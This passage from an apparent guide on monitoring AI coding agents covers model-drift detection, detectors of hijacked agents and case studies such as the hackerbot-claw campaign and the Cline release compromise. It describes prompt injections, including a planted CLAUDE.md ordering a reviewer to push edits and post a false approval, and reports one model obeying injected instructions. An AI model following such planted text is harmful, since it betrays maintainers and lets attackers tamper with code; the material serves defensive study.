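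where āᵢ is the average log probability of token i, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. As with the MMD, random shuffles show how large S would be if nothing had changed.

The researchers altered five small open models in 290 ways, through further training, added noise and deleted weights. They measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of further training. The two-sample test scored 0.670, and a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, running log-probability tracking every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the two-sample test and $332 for the algebra questions. Log-probability tracking's advantage over the algebra questions is mainly its lower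 cost, because the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap considerably.

Access is the main obstacle. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, so one-token checks are impossible there.

The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no way to confirm these, so they counted only very large shifts. Two providers declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

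One study found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, including a dated GPT-4o snapshot for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 configuration codes. The two studies cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that a new code often comes with little change in the model's answers. A team that raised an alarm at every new code would therefore get many false alarms and soon start to ignore them.

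### Methods that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that detects small changes without access to token probabilities. It searches for prompts, called border inputs, that produce a near-tie between candidates for the first token of the answer. These near-ties make an exact rerun unreliable, but they are useful for detection because even a slight change to the model can alter which token is most likely.

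The method sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one first token. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. The basic version of the test reports a change if a token appears in only one of the reference and the new sample.

This basic test gives too many false alarms when there are few new samples. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all show the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The researchers therefore use five border inputs, measure how far the token shares for each have moved from the reference, and average the five results.

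On a similar benchmark of altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At that price, the best text-only rival, a version of the two-sample test, reached 0.61. Daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days also found eight lasting changes. In one of these, Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model, as recorded in its public changelog.

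The method found border inputs for 73% to 78% of the 131 services in a broader search. It fails when a provider hides the start of a model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible. The study also used cheap services, so its results provide less evidence about the expensive models that many coding agents use.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUC |
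|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Whole answers | Text | $146 | 0.670 |
| Border inputs | First token on near-tied prompts | Text | $2.20 | 0.9 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |

The figure for border inputs comes from a separate set of alterations, so small differences between the scores mean little.

Other methods have narrower uses. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by the biases in their answers when they are asked to pick something at random, such as a number. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares linguistic features of longer texts. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect when a provider secretly sends some requests to a different model. When 10% of requests were switched, it detected this after a few hundred queries, without excessive false alarms on 26 services that had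 not switched models, but the tester also has to score the answers on their own graphics processor.

None of these methods shows whether a change is harmful, and probes sent directly to the model can't detect an edit to the harness. A team can run a cheap probe every hour and a canary set of realistic tasks every day, and rerun the canary set whenever the probe raises an alarm.

### Detecting a rise from 2% to 5%

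Suppose an agent fixes bugs, and the pipeline's checks normally flag 2% of its patches. The team wants to know if that rate rises to 5%.

One option is to compare two windows of equal length, one from before and one from now. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The normal approximation gives the number of runs needed in each window:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585.

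The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%. A common variant of the formula gives 588, so the team needs about 590 runs in each window.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, updates a score after every run instead. Each run adds the logarithm of how much more likely its result would be at the 5% rate than at the 2% rate:

- flagged: ln(0.05/0.02) = +0.916
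- not flagged: ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.031

The score starts at zero and never falls below it:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ),

where xₜ is the value for run t. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, here 4. Starting from zero, five flagged runs within a stretch of 23 are enough.

At the 5% rate, the score gains an average of 0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0163 per run. Dividing 4 by this gives about 250 runs to detect the rise. At the normal 2% rate, the score loses an average of 0.0121 per run, and an alarm needs an unlucky cluster of flagged patches. A standard approximation for the average number of runs between false alarms, with threshold h, is

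(eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0121 = (54.6 − 5) / 0.0121 ≈ 4,100,

or roughly one false alarm in 4,000 runs. For an agent that makes 100 patches a day, that means detecting the rise in two or three days and investigating a false alarm about every six weeks. At ten patches a day, detection would take nearly a month.

Both figures assume that runs are independent, that the normal rate is exactly 2%, and that the rate jumps to 5% at once. They also assume that the score lands exactly on the threshold, although a flagged run usually carries it past. The estimate of 250 also ignores the floor that keeps the score from falling below zero during a series of clean patches. Correcting for the floor and the overshoot gives about 200 runs to detect the rise and about 5,700 between false alarms.

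The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same kind of test to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, gives an average of at least eʰ steps before a false alarm, which is only 55 here. A team can measure its own average with the procedure in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which runs the test over a long stretch of outputs known to be normal, resets it after each alarm, and divides the number of outputs by the number of alarms.

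The gap between 590 and 250 exaggerates the CUSUM's advantage, because the CUSUM assumes the normal rate is known. With the same assumption, the fixed comparison would need only one window of about 230 runs. But the team would still have to decide when each window starts, and a rise halfway through a window would be diluted by the normal runs before it. The CUSUM avoids this because it can raise an alarm after any run.

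The CUSUM is also tuned to one size of change. The average step is positive only when more than about 3.3% of patches are flagged, so a lasting rise from 2% to 3% might go unnoticed for a long time. A team that cares about smaller rises has to choose a lower target rate and wait longer for an alarm.

An alarm does not identify the cause of a change. If the canaries now fail in the pipeline but pass when sent directly to the model, the team should look at recent changes to the prompt and harness. If they still pass both ways, the team should check whether the agent is now receiving harder bugs.

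### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how a provider's own tests can miss serving faults. Between August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic says that all three were accidental and that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started to send about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread requests across servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous one, so some people had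 a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied on 25 August to servers using Google's TPU chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 had been hiding the third fault. The workaround addressed an earlier problem. The chips that jointly chose each token used different levels of numerical precision, so they could disagree about which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out. On 26 August, Anthropic's engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround. This exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which could give badly wrong results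 depending on the model's setup and how many requests a server was handling together. The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases changes to a small group first. These measures missed the three faults partly because the evaluations were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test could still be right. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation.

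A customer's canaries could easily have missed the problem too. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a set of 100 independent requests had only a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Requests within one conversation would have been even less informative, because they tended to stay on the same server. The CUSUM in the example above would rarely have raised an alarm at that rate, because even if the checks had flagged every misdirected answer, the total rate of flagged answers would have risen only from 2% to about 2.8%. At the 16% peak, the total would have reached nearly 18% and quickly triggered the alarm.

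According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), customers did not get a full explanation until 17 September, about six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters.

### When the harness causes the decline

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time, the problems came from three changes to the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and the software development kit that developers use to build their own agents, but not the model itself or Anthropic's API.

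| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Faster answers, but users found Claude less intelligent |
| Fault in clearing old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

The second change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the harness deleted it again on every later turn. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. A canary set of short, fresh sessions would also have missed the fault, because it appeared only after a long pause.

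The instruction to write less had shown no problems in several weeks of internal tests. The 3% drop appeared only when engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. Meanwhile, security professionals had warned that the quality of Claude's code might have become dangerously poor (Fortune, 2026).

Canaries sent directly to the model would have shown no change in any of these cases, so a team running only those might have concluded that its users were mistaken. Canaries sent through Claude Code could have caught the lower effort setting and the prompt instruction, though a 3% drop takes many runs to detect.

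Some investigations find no main cause. After users complained about OpenAI's Codex in autumn 2025, its developers spent a week looking for problems. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a fault in how Codex constrained its output made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell when Codex had to summarise a long conversation several times, which was happening in more sessions. Users were also connecting more tools, so part of the decline probably came from changes in how people used Codex.

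After that search, in January 2026, a user reported another fault and a way to reproduce it. The fault was in security code that Codex ran at startup. According to the user's own account, johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, it had been in every affected release since 1 October, throughout OpenAI's investigation.

A team can avoid some of these surprises by pinning the harness and testing each new version before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes writing down what the component must do, such as produce valid JSON or code that passes its security tests, and blocking any update that fails these requirements until someone reviews it. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a development team that runs each candidate version of its coding agent against a reference version. Because the comparison keeps a full record of each run, one decline could be traced to a crash in the harness.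 This kind of test can't block a change on the provider's servers, so a team still needs to monitor the component after release.

### Missed changes and false alarms

A canary set can reveal only changes that affect its inputs. If a model writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Uyghurs, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek-R1, a canary set without that word will not reveal the weakness. Adding a sample of recent real inputs every month helps the set reflect current use, but it may still miss a deliberate trigger. The original canaries should remain unchanged so that old and new results stay comparable.

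A provider that knows a tester's probes could also tune a new system to give the old answers to them, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out. They describe a remedy in which the provider runs the model on protected hardware that signs each response together with a description of the exact system. Customers can't set this up alone, and the infrastructure does not yet exist at commercial scale. Probes are therefore much better at finding accidental changes than at exposing a dishonest provider.

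Slow change is hard to detect if the baseline moves with it. If the flagged rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 2% to 5% over 30 weeks, and the team compares each week with the average of the previous four, the difference is only about 0.25 points each time. Near the start, detecting it with the same error rates as before would take about 52,000 runs in each window, so the rate could more than double without an alarm. A fixed baseline from a period the team has examined solves this, as long as nobody replaces it without recording why.

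Each additional measure a team tests adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each measure is tested at the 0.25% level. Gao and colleagues used this correction when they combined results from three sets of prompts. The correction makes each test less sensitive, so the fixed comparison of 2% with 5% would need about 1,110 runs in each window instead of 590.

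The same applies to the CUSUM. Twenty independent charts that each give a false alarm every 4,000 runs would together give one every 200 runs, which is sooner than a single chart would typically detect a real rise. Raising the threshold from 4 to 7 would reduce the combined rate to about one false alarm every 4,500 runs, but detecting a real rise would then take about 430 runs by the simple estimate.

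Checking the same measure too often also raises the risk of false alarms. A test designed for one comparison at the 5% level will give a false alarm much more often if the team repeats it every day as data accumulate and stops at the first significant result. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a sequential test that keeps the false-alarm rate within its stated limit however often the tester looks. For most teams, it is simpler to set alarms on only two or three measures, such as the flagged rate and the share of planted flaws that the reviewer finds, and to check the rest only after one of those alarms goes off.

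## Detecting a compromised run or release

Drift tests compare many runs to find a lasting change, but an attacker may need only one run. For example, a triage job can leak a token one night and behave normally on the nights before and after. To catch the leak, a team has to know what each job usually does and notice when a run does something else.

### Signals and where to collect them

A hijacked agent has to act on something outside the model, and those actions leave traces in several places.

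| Signal | Where to collect it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to an unfamiliar address | Network monitor on the runner | A service moves to a new domain |
| Reading a file or process memory that holds credentials | Operating-system monitor on the runner | A tool logs in as usual |
| Unfamiliar sequence of tool calls | Harness log | A new kind of task |
| Cache write by a job that normally writes none | Job logs and the repository's cache list | Someone adds caching to the workflow |
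| New publishing account, missing provenance or new install script | Package registry | A maintainer publishes by hand |
| Unusual use of a model key | Model provider's usage records | A busy day |

The network and operating-system monitors should run outside the agent, since a hijacked agent may misreport what it did. StepSecurity's Harden-Runner monitor records each outbound connection and the process that made it. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that watches network and kernel events on the machine and links them to the agent's exchanges with its model, so an investigator can see which exchange led to a suspicious command.

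A team can check whether a model key has been stolen by comparing the provider's usage times with the pipeline's run times. If the key belongs to a single workflow, any use while that workflow is idle suggests theft.

### Learning what a job normally does

StepSecurity's *Baseline* explains how Harden-Runner learns a job's usual network destinations. By default, it monitors 100 runs before raising any alarms. It then marks the job as stable once 50 runs have passed without a new destination. A changelog links each new destination to the run that first contacted it, and a team can turn the learned list into a policy that blocks everything else. The team should review the list before doing so, because it may include destinations from a run that was already compromised.

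Fifty runs with no new destination are still compatible with a harmless new destination appearing in up to 7.1% of runs, by the Wilson formula used earlier for clean security tests. Calling the behavior "stable" after fifty such runs therefore overstates the evidence.

Harmless changes can also affect many jobs at once. On 28 April 2025, Harden-Runner began flagging connections to an unfamiliar GitHub address in several companies' workflows. *Harden-Runner Detects New Traffic to Across Multiple Customers* (Akhigbe, 2025) reports that GitHub had started serving release files from a new subdomain. Allowing every GitHub subdomain would have prevented the false alarms, but an earlier attack had delivered its malware from another subdomain of the same domain. StepSecurity had to ask GitHub whether the change was genuine. Participants in an industry meeting favoured automatic comparison with past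 builds, but they also said that developers still have to judge the anomalies (*S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025).

An issue labeler is easy to baseline because it reads an issue, calls a model and applies a label. A general coding agent is harder to baseline because its job may involve installing a new package, searching the web or inspecting a log on any given day. In *DriftNet* (2026), six of the detector's 14 false alarms were in coding tasks and six were in web tasks. Some of the coding sessions contained security patches, clean-up commands and log inspection, which resemble what an intruder does after breaking in. The detector gave 12 of the 14 a probability of attack above 99%, so a somewhat higher threshold would have removed few of them.

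### Detectors trained on agent traces

Some detectors examine the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns the normal order of calls from past runs, then checks whether each new sequence follows that order and makes sense for the task. The researchers tested it on two agents with narrow jobs, one in healthcare and one in procurement, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sequences for each. It scored 0.93 and 0.96 respectively on F1, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alerts that are correct.

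*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) also covers only agents with a specific purpose. It records where each argument of a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an untrusted web page. A classifier decides the clear cases, an approved list decides some others, and a model judges the rest. The system does not cover attacks that change only the agent's text, so it would miss an attack that made a code-review agent overlook a flaw.

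Attacks are easier to detect from the text of an agent's tool calls than from metadata alone. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained a detector on tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments. It had an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the text of the arguments and responses, the AUC rose to 0.917. A simpler tree-based classifier using the same text reached 0.975.

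| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and colleagues | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 94.3% | about 5% |
| Zavrak, tree-based classifier | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |

The last two rows come from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026). AlignmentCheck is a published prompt with which a model judges whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. Its false-alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift, which includes harmless sessions chosen to look suspicious. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the normal runs used to measure it.

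Detectors that learn from examples can also fail on data unlike their training data. Abbasi and colleagues trained five on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where none did better than guessing. One of them had an AUC of 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo instead, but it had mostly learned to recognise AgentDojo's fixed attack phrases. New tools can also cause false alarms. When the researchers hid all the tool names from a detector that had relied on them, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. A team that adopts a trained detector should test it on the team's own normal runs, and again after adding tools.

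### Two malicious runs in 10,000

Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal sessions, 16% to 86% of sessions were attacks or anomalies. These are probably much rarer in real pipelines, so a larger share of alerts there would be false alarms.

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs in a month, and an attacker hijacks two of them. A detector catches 99% of hijacked runs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. On average it produces

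2 × 0.99 = 1.98 true alerts and 9,998 × 0.01 = 99.98 false ones.

Only 1.9% of the alerts are true, or about one in 50. At 15 minutes each, investigating them all would take about 25 hours. In general, the share of alerts that are true, called precision, is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of runs that are malicious, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, F matters much more than D. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would barely help here, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double the precision.

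*StepShield* (2026) reports a detector that catches 95.4% of malicious runs and falsely flags 5.6% of benign ones, and calculates that about 60% of its alerts are correct when 8.1% of runs are malicious. If two in 10,000 runs were malicious, the same detector would raise about 560 false alarms over those 10,000 runs, and about 0.3% of its alerts would be correct.

The table shows how some changes would affect the company's detector.

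| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, all runs | 1.98 | 99.98 | 1.9% |
| One signal, only the 1,000 runs that read outsiders' text | 1.98 | 9.98 | 17% |
| Two independent signals | 1.78 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Two signals that often share a harmless cause | 1.78 | 20.00 | 8% |
| Narrow permitted set, with 0.01% false alarms | 1.98 | 1.00 | 66% |

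The second row assumes that both hijacked runs are among the 1,000 that read outsiders' text. In the rows with two signals, the second signal catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of normal runs, and an alert requires both signals. If the signals are independent, only one normal run in 10,000 triggers both. If a fifth of the first signal's false alarms also trigger the second, most of the benefit disappears. GitHub's new subdomain, for example, could have triggered both a "new destination" rule and a "rare destination" rule. It is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an unfamiliar destination and a read of a credential file.

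A scanner that looks for injected instructions could also provide the second signal, but false alarm rates vary widely between scanners. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found rates from zero to over 90% on harmless tool outputs. One scanner, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, so testing it only on ordinary text would have understated its false alarms on tool outputs.

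Decoys, such as fake keys, are another candidate because a normal job has no reason to touch them. *AgentShield* (2026) uses this kind of deception in its detector and tests it for false alarms in 485 runs without attacks. Even zero false alarms in 485 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 0.8%, or about 80 in 10,000 runs.

A short list of permitted network destinations usually gives the most benefit for the effort. If a labeler needs to contact only GitHub and its model provider, a connection to any other destination is worth an alert, and a firewall can also block it. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.01% by counting would take about 38,400 clean runs, but for a job this simple, a team can identify the necessary destinations from the workflow itself. A team can't do this for a coding agent with open internet access.

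A detector with low precision can still be useful. A team that would otherwise read all 10,000 runs can read 102 instead, and an alert can delay a release automatically. But because precision is low, the team should not assume that a flagged run is malicious.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In February and March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked workflows in at least seven public repositories. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, Varun Sharma (2026) reconstructed the attacks from workflow files and logs. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks.

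| Project | Boundary that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Workflow ran an outsider's code with a write token | Code ran and the token was stolen |
| Akri | Any user's comment could start a script from a fork | Code ran |
| Trivy | Workflow ran an outsider's code with access to secrets | Token theft and takeover of the repository |
| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | Branch name reached a shell as code | Code probably ran |
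| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | File name reached a shell as code | Code probably ran |
| RustPython | Branch name reached a shell as code | Shell evaluated it, but the main payload did not run |
| Ambient Code | Reviewer loaded an outsider's instruction file | Claude refused |

Six of the seven attacks used ordinary workflow flaws and would have worked the same way without a model in the pipeline.

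Sharma's article gives three different totals for successful attacks: at least four, five and at least six. Five matches the three projects where code execution is confirmed plus the two where it is likely, and six adds RustPython, where execution was partial. The figure of four may be left over from an earlier version of the article, which Sharma updated as the campaign continued. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also reports five but includes RustPython among them, which doesn't fit the evidence that the payload failed there.

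The attacks left clear traces in network activity and timing. Each tried to contact the same outside domain, which none of the jobs had any reason to use, so a narrow list of permitted destinations would have exposed them. In Microsoft's workflow, a step that should take milliseconds paused for 2 minutes and 38 seconds. In Trivy's, setting up the Go programming language took over five minutes.

At Trivy, the attacker used the stolen token to change the repository 19 minutes after the workflow ran. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious editor extension. Zavrak's detector and the ones Abbasi and colleagues tested score a session only after it ends. Those scores can help an investigation, but a job with a powerful token also needs a monitor that blocks connections during the run.

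### What a model's refusal is worth

The attack on Ambient Code replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the README, push the change and post a false approval. The workflow let any GitHub user start the AI reviewer, which then received the attacker's version of CLAUDE.md. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the injection, warned the maintainers and posted an honest review. It did so again when the attacker disguised the instructions as review guidelines in a second pull request.

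Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held, but the article also describes a tool restriction that would have prevented Claude from editing files or pushing code. Claude was still allowed to comment on pull requests, so only its refusal protected against the false approval.

A refusal like this is a valuable alert because Claude identified the file, quoted the instructions and explained their purpose, which is far more than a network monitor can offer. The harness should send such a warning to the security team and post it on the pull request. It could also suspend further runs for the attacker's account, since in this case the attacker tried again.

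The absence of a refusal is much weaker evidence that no injection occurred. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, obeyed the injected instruction in every one of Khan's tests on the Cline workflow. Because a successful injection can suppress the refusal, a team needs other signals that don't depend on the model's judgement.

Refusals and warnings can also be mistaken. Instruction files are supposed to contain instructions, so a malicious one is hard to distinguish from a strict but genuine one. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) found that one detector, PromptArmor, misclassified many harmless files for this reason. A team can measure its reviewer's false alarms by giving it past changes to the project's real instruction files.

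Ambient Code's harness had also logged a warning that it was bypassing the permission check for an outsider, but the run continued. The warning did not depend on Claude recognising anything, and a rule that stopped the job at that point would have kept the attacker's file from reaching the model.

### How the Cline release came to light

The main program in the unauthorised Cline release was unchanged. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that StepSecurity's monitor flagged the release because it was published from an ordinary account, clinebotorg, rather than through GitHub Actions, had no provenance record, and included a new install script.

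Tools from two other companies detected some of the same signs. Endor Labs' system compares each version of a package with the previous one, and *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) lists the same three differences. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes a tool that flagged the install script when someone tried to install the package.

Publishing by hand with a token both changes the publishing account and loses the provenance record, so these two signals are not independent. A maintainer's hurried but legitimate release would show both. The install script is separate evidence, and the combination made the release much more suspicious.

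Missing provenance is also informative only if the project normally provides it. Likhith says that all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing. The metadata that Plate prints can't confirm this, because Plate compares the malicious release with a nightly build whose name appears to contain a timestamp about 50 minutes later. A valid provenance record doesn't show that a release is safe, either. The TanStack packages in the May attack had valid records, but StepSecurity's package analyser still detected the attack, according to Kurmi (2026).

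Plate recommends that maintainers who adopt trusted publishing also turn off publishing with ordinary tokens. Cline apparently had not done so. If it had, npm would have rejected the release.

StepSecurity's alert came hours before Cline withdrew the version. During those hours, the alert protected only people whose tools acted on it. A project needs to receive alerts about its own packages and have someone on call who can withdraw a release.

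Cline's own pipeline had shown earlier signs when nightly jobs failed during a clean-up step between 31 January and 3 February. Khan says genuine failures of this step are extremely rare. The job that published nightly versions to npm failed in the same way. Its log also recorded a successful cache restore, although the restored entry apparently lacked the packages the job needed.

Khan noticed these failures because he was checking Cline's public logs for signs that someone had exploited the flaw he had reported. Cline credits him with identifying them and does not mention an alert of its own. An investigation on 3 February would have given Cline two weeks to revoke the npm token before someone used it.

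Nightly jobs fail for many ordinary reasons, so people would soon ignore alerts for every failure. A narrower rule could have caught this case by alerting the security team when a job that holds publishing credentials fails in a step that almost never fails, or restores a cache that is missing expected files.

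## Finding what caused an unexpected output

An alert can identify a bad output without showing what caused it. Suppose the bug-fixing agent from the date-picker example is working on another bug. It searches for related reports and reads issue 187, which a stranger opened. Its patch fixes the bug but also makes the release workflow skip its tests, which nobody asked for. Issue 187 includes a complaint that the tests are unreliable and hold up releases. The complaint could be an attack, an honest opinion that misled the agent, or unrelated to the change.

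### Preserving the run and confirming the component

The investigators first copy everything the run left behind, including the run record and any caches that a later job could overwrite, before logs expire or someone edits the issue. They should do this before asking the agent any questions, because each question adds text to its session. They should run replays in a throwaway repository, as in the earlier security tests, because a replay that reproduces the fault may also repeat the damage.

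Next, the investigators confirm which component produced the output. If the hash of the merged patch differs from the hash in the agent's record, a person or another job changed the patch afterwards, and replaying the agent would test the wrong component. If the hashes match, they check which model generated the patch.

A gateway can misreport the model's name. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a way to identify the model behind an agent from how it uses tools. The method was right more than 94% of the time, even when the system prompt told the model to deny its identity. But a later test identifies only the model in use at that time, so the saved response is still the main evidence about the original run.

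### Seven possible causes

The investigators should list the possible causes before running any replays, so that they don't stop at the first plausible one.

| Possible cause | What to change in a replay | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | Remove the suspect text | The action becomes rarer |
| Planted configuration file | Restore the project's own file | The action becomes rarer |
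| Changed model | Use the previous snapshot | The action becomes rarer |
| Harness or serving fault | Use the previous harness, or another platform that offers the same model | The action becomes rarer |
| Ambiguous instruction | State the missing limit explicitly | The action becomes rarer |
| Chance variation | Nothing | The action appears only occasionally |
| The model's learned tendencies | Remove all suspect text and try similar tasks | The action persists |

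Several of these causes can be present at once. An ambiguous instruction may leave room for an injection, and a learned tendency may make the model more likely to follow the injected instructions. Replays can't reproduce a serving fault that ended before they began.

A replay can start at the beginning of the run or just before the bad action. Starting late takes less computation and keeps the earlier steps identical, but the model continues from decisions it has already made. Either way, the agent may make a tool call that the original run did not, and the log will have no result for it. The investigators then need a working copy of the tool or a simulated result, which may be unrealistic.

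### Replaying with and without the suspect issue

The investigators replay the run 20 times with issue 187 in the search results and 20 times without it, keeping everything else the same. They alternate between the two versions so that a change on the provider's servers would affect both. They decide in advance what counts as the bad action, and a script checks each patch for it. The agent disables the tests in 18 of the 20 runs with the issue and in none of the 20 without it.

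Chance is a very poor explanation for this difference. If the issue had no effect, the 18 bad runs would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40. The probability that all of them would fall in the group with the issue is

C(20, 18) / C(40, 18) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 600 million, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

However, zero in 20 does not mean that the agent never disables the tests without the issue. If it does so at a rate p, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

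p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

The earlier table for clean security tests gave 16.1% for 20 runs because it used a two-sided Wilson interval.

The corresponding lower limit for 18 in 20 is 71.7%. Even at these unfavourable limits, the issue raises the rate of bad runs from about 14% to 72%. At least 1 − 0.14/0.72, or 81%, of the bad runs with the issue would then have gone differently without it. The original run was probably one of them, if the replays reproduce its conditions.

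The result does not show which part of the issue matters, because removing the issue also shortens the prompt and removes everything else the stranger wrote. A better comparison replaces only the complaint about the tests with a harmless sentence of similar length. If the agent then no longer takes the action, the complaint is the part that matters. This does not show that the stranger meant to manipulate the agent.

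### When the text and the model are both causes

Suppose the team had switched to a new model snapshot a week before the bad patch. The investigators repeat both sets of replays with the old snapshot and get these results:

| | Issue 187 present | Issue 187 absent |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Old snapshot | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Either removing the issue or going back to the old snapshot almost eliminates the action. The issue and the switch to the new snapshot are therefore both causes, because the action depends on their combination. The switch would not explain the bad patch if the old snapshot had also disabled the tests in 18 runs with the issue, and the issue would not explain it if the new snapshot had disabled them in 18 runs without the issue.

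It makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the increase to each cause. With the new snapshot, removing the issue lowers the rate by 90 percentage points. With the issue present, restoring the old snapshot lowers it by 85. These reductions add up to 175 points, but the total increase was only 90.

In the GitInject tests, too, the outcome depended on the combination of the text, the model and the way the harness presented the text.

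### Locating the responsible text by removing parts of it

The investigators in this case already suspected one issue. If an agent has read hundreds of passages, investigators can't run 40 full replays to test each one. Context-tracing methods rank the passages by their influence on the output, so investigators know which to test first.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method that removes random parts of the context and measures how the probability of the original output changes:

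1. Divide the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset to keep. In the vector v, vᵢ is 1 if source i stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Calculate f(v), the probability that the model would write the original output from this reduced context.
4. Convert the probability to log-odds, ln[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], which can take any value.
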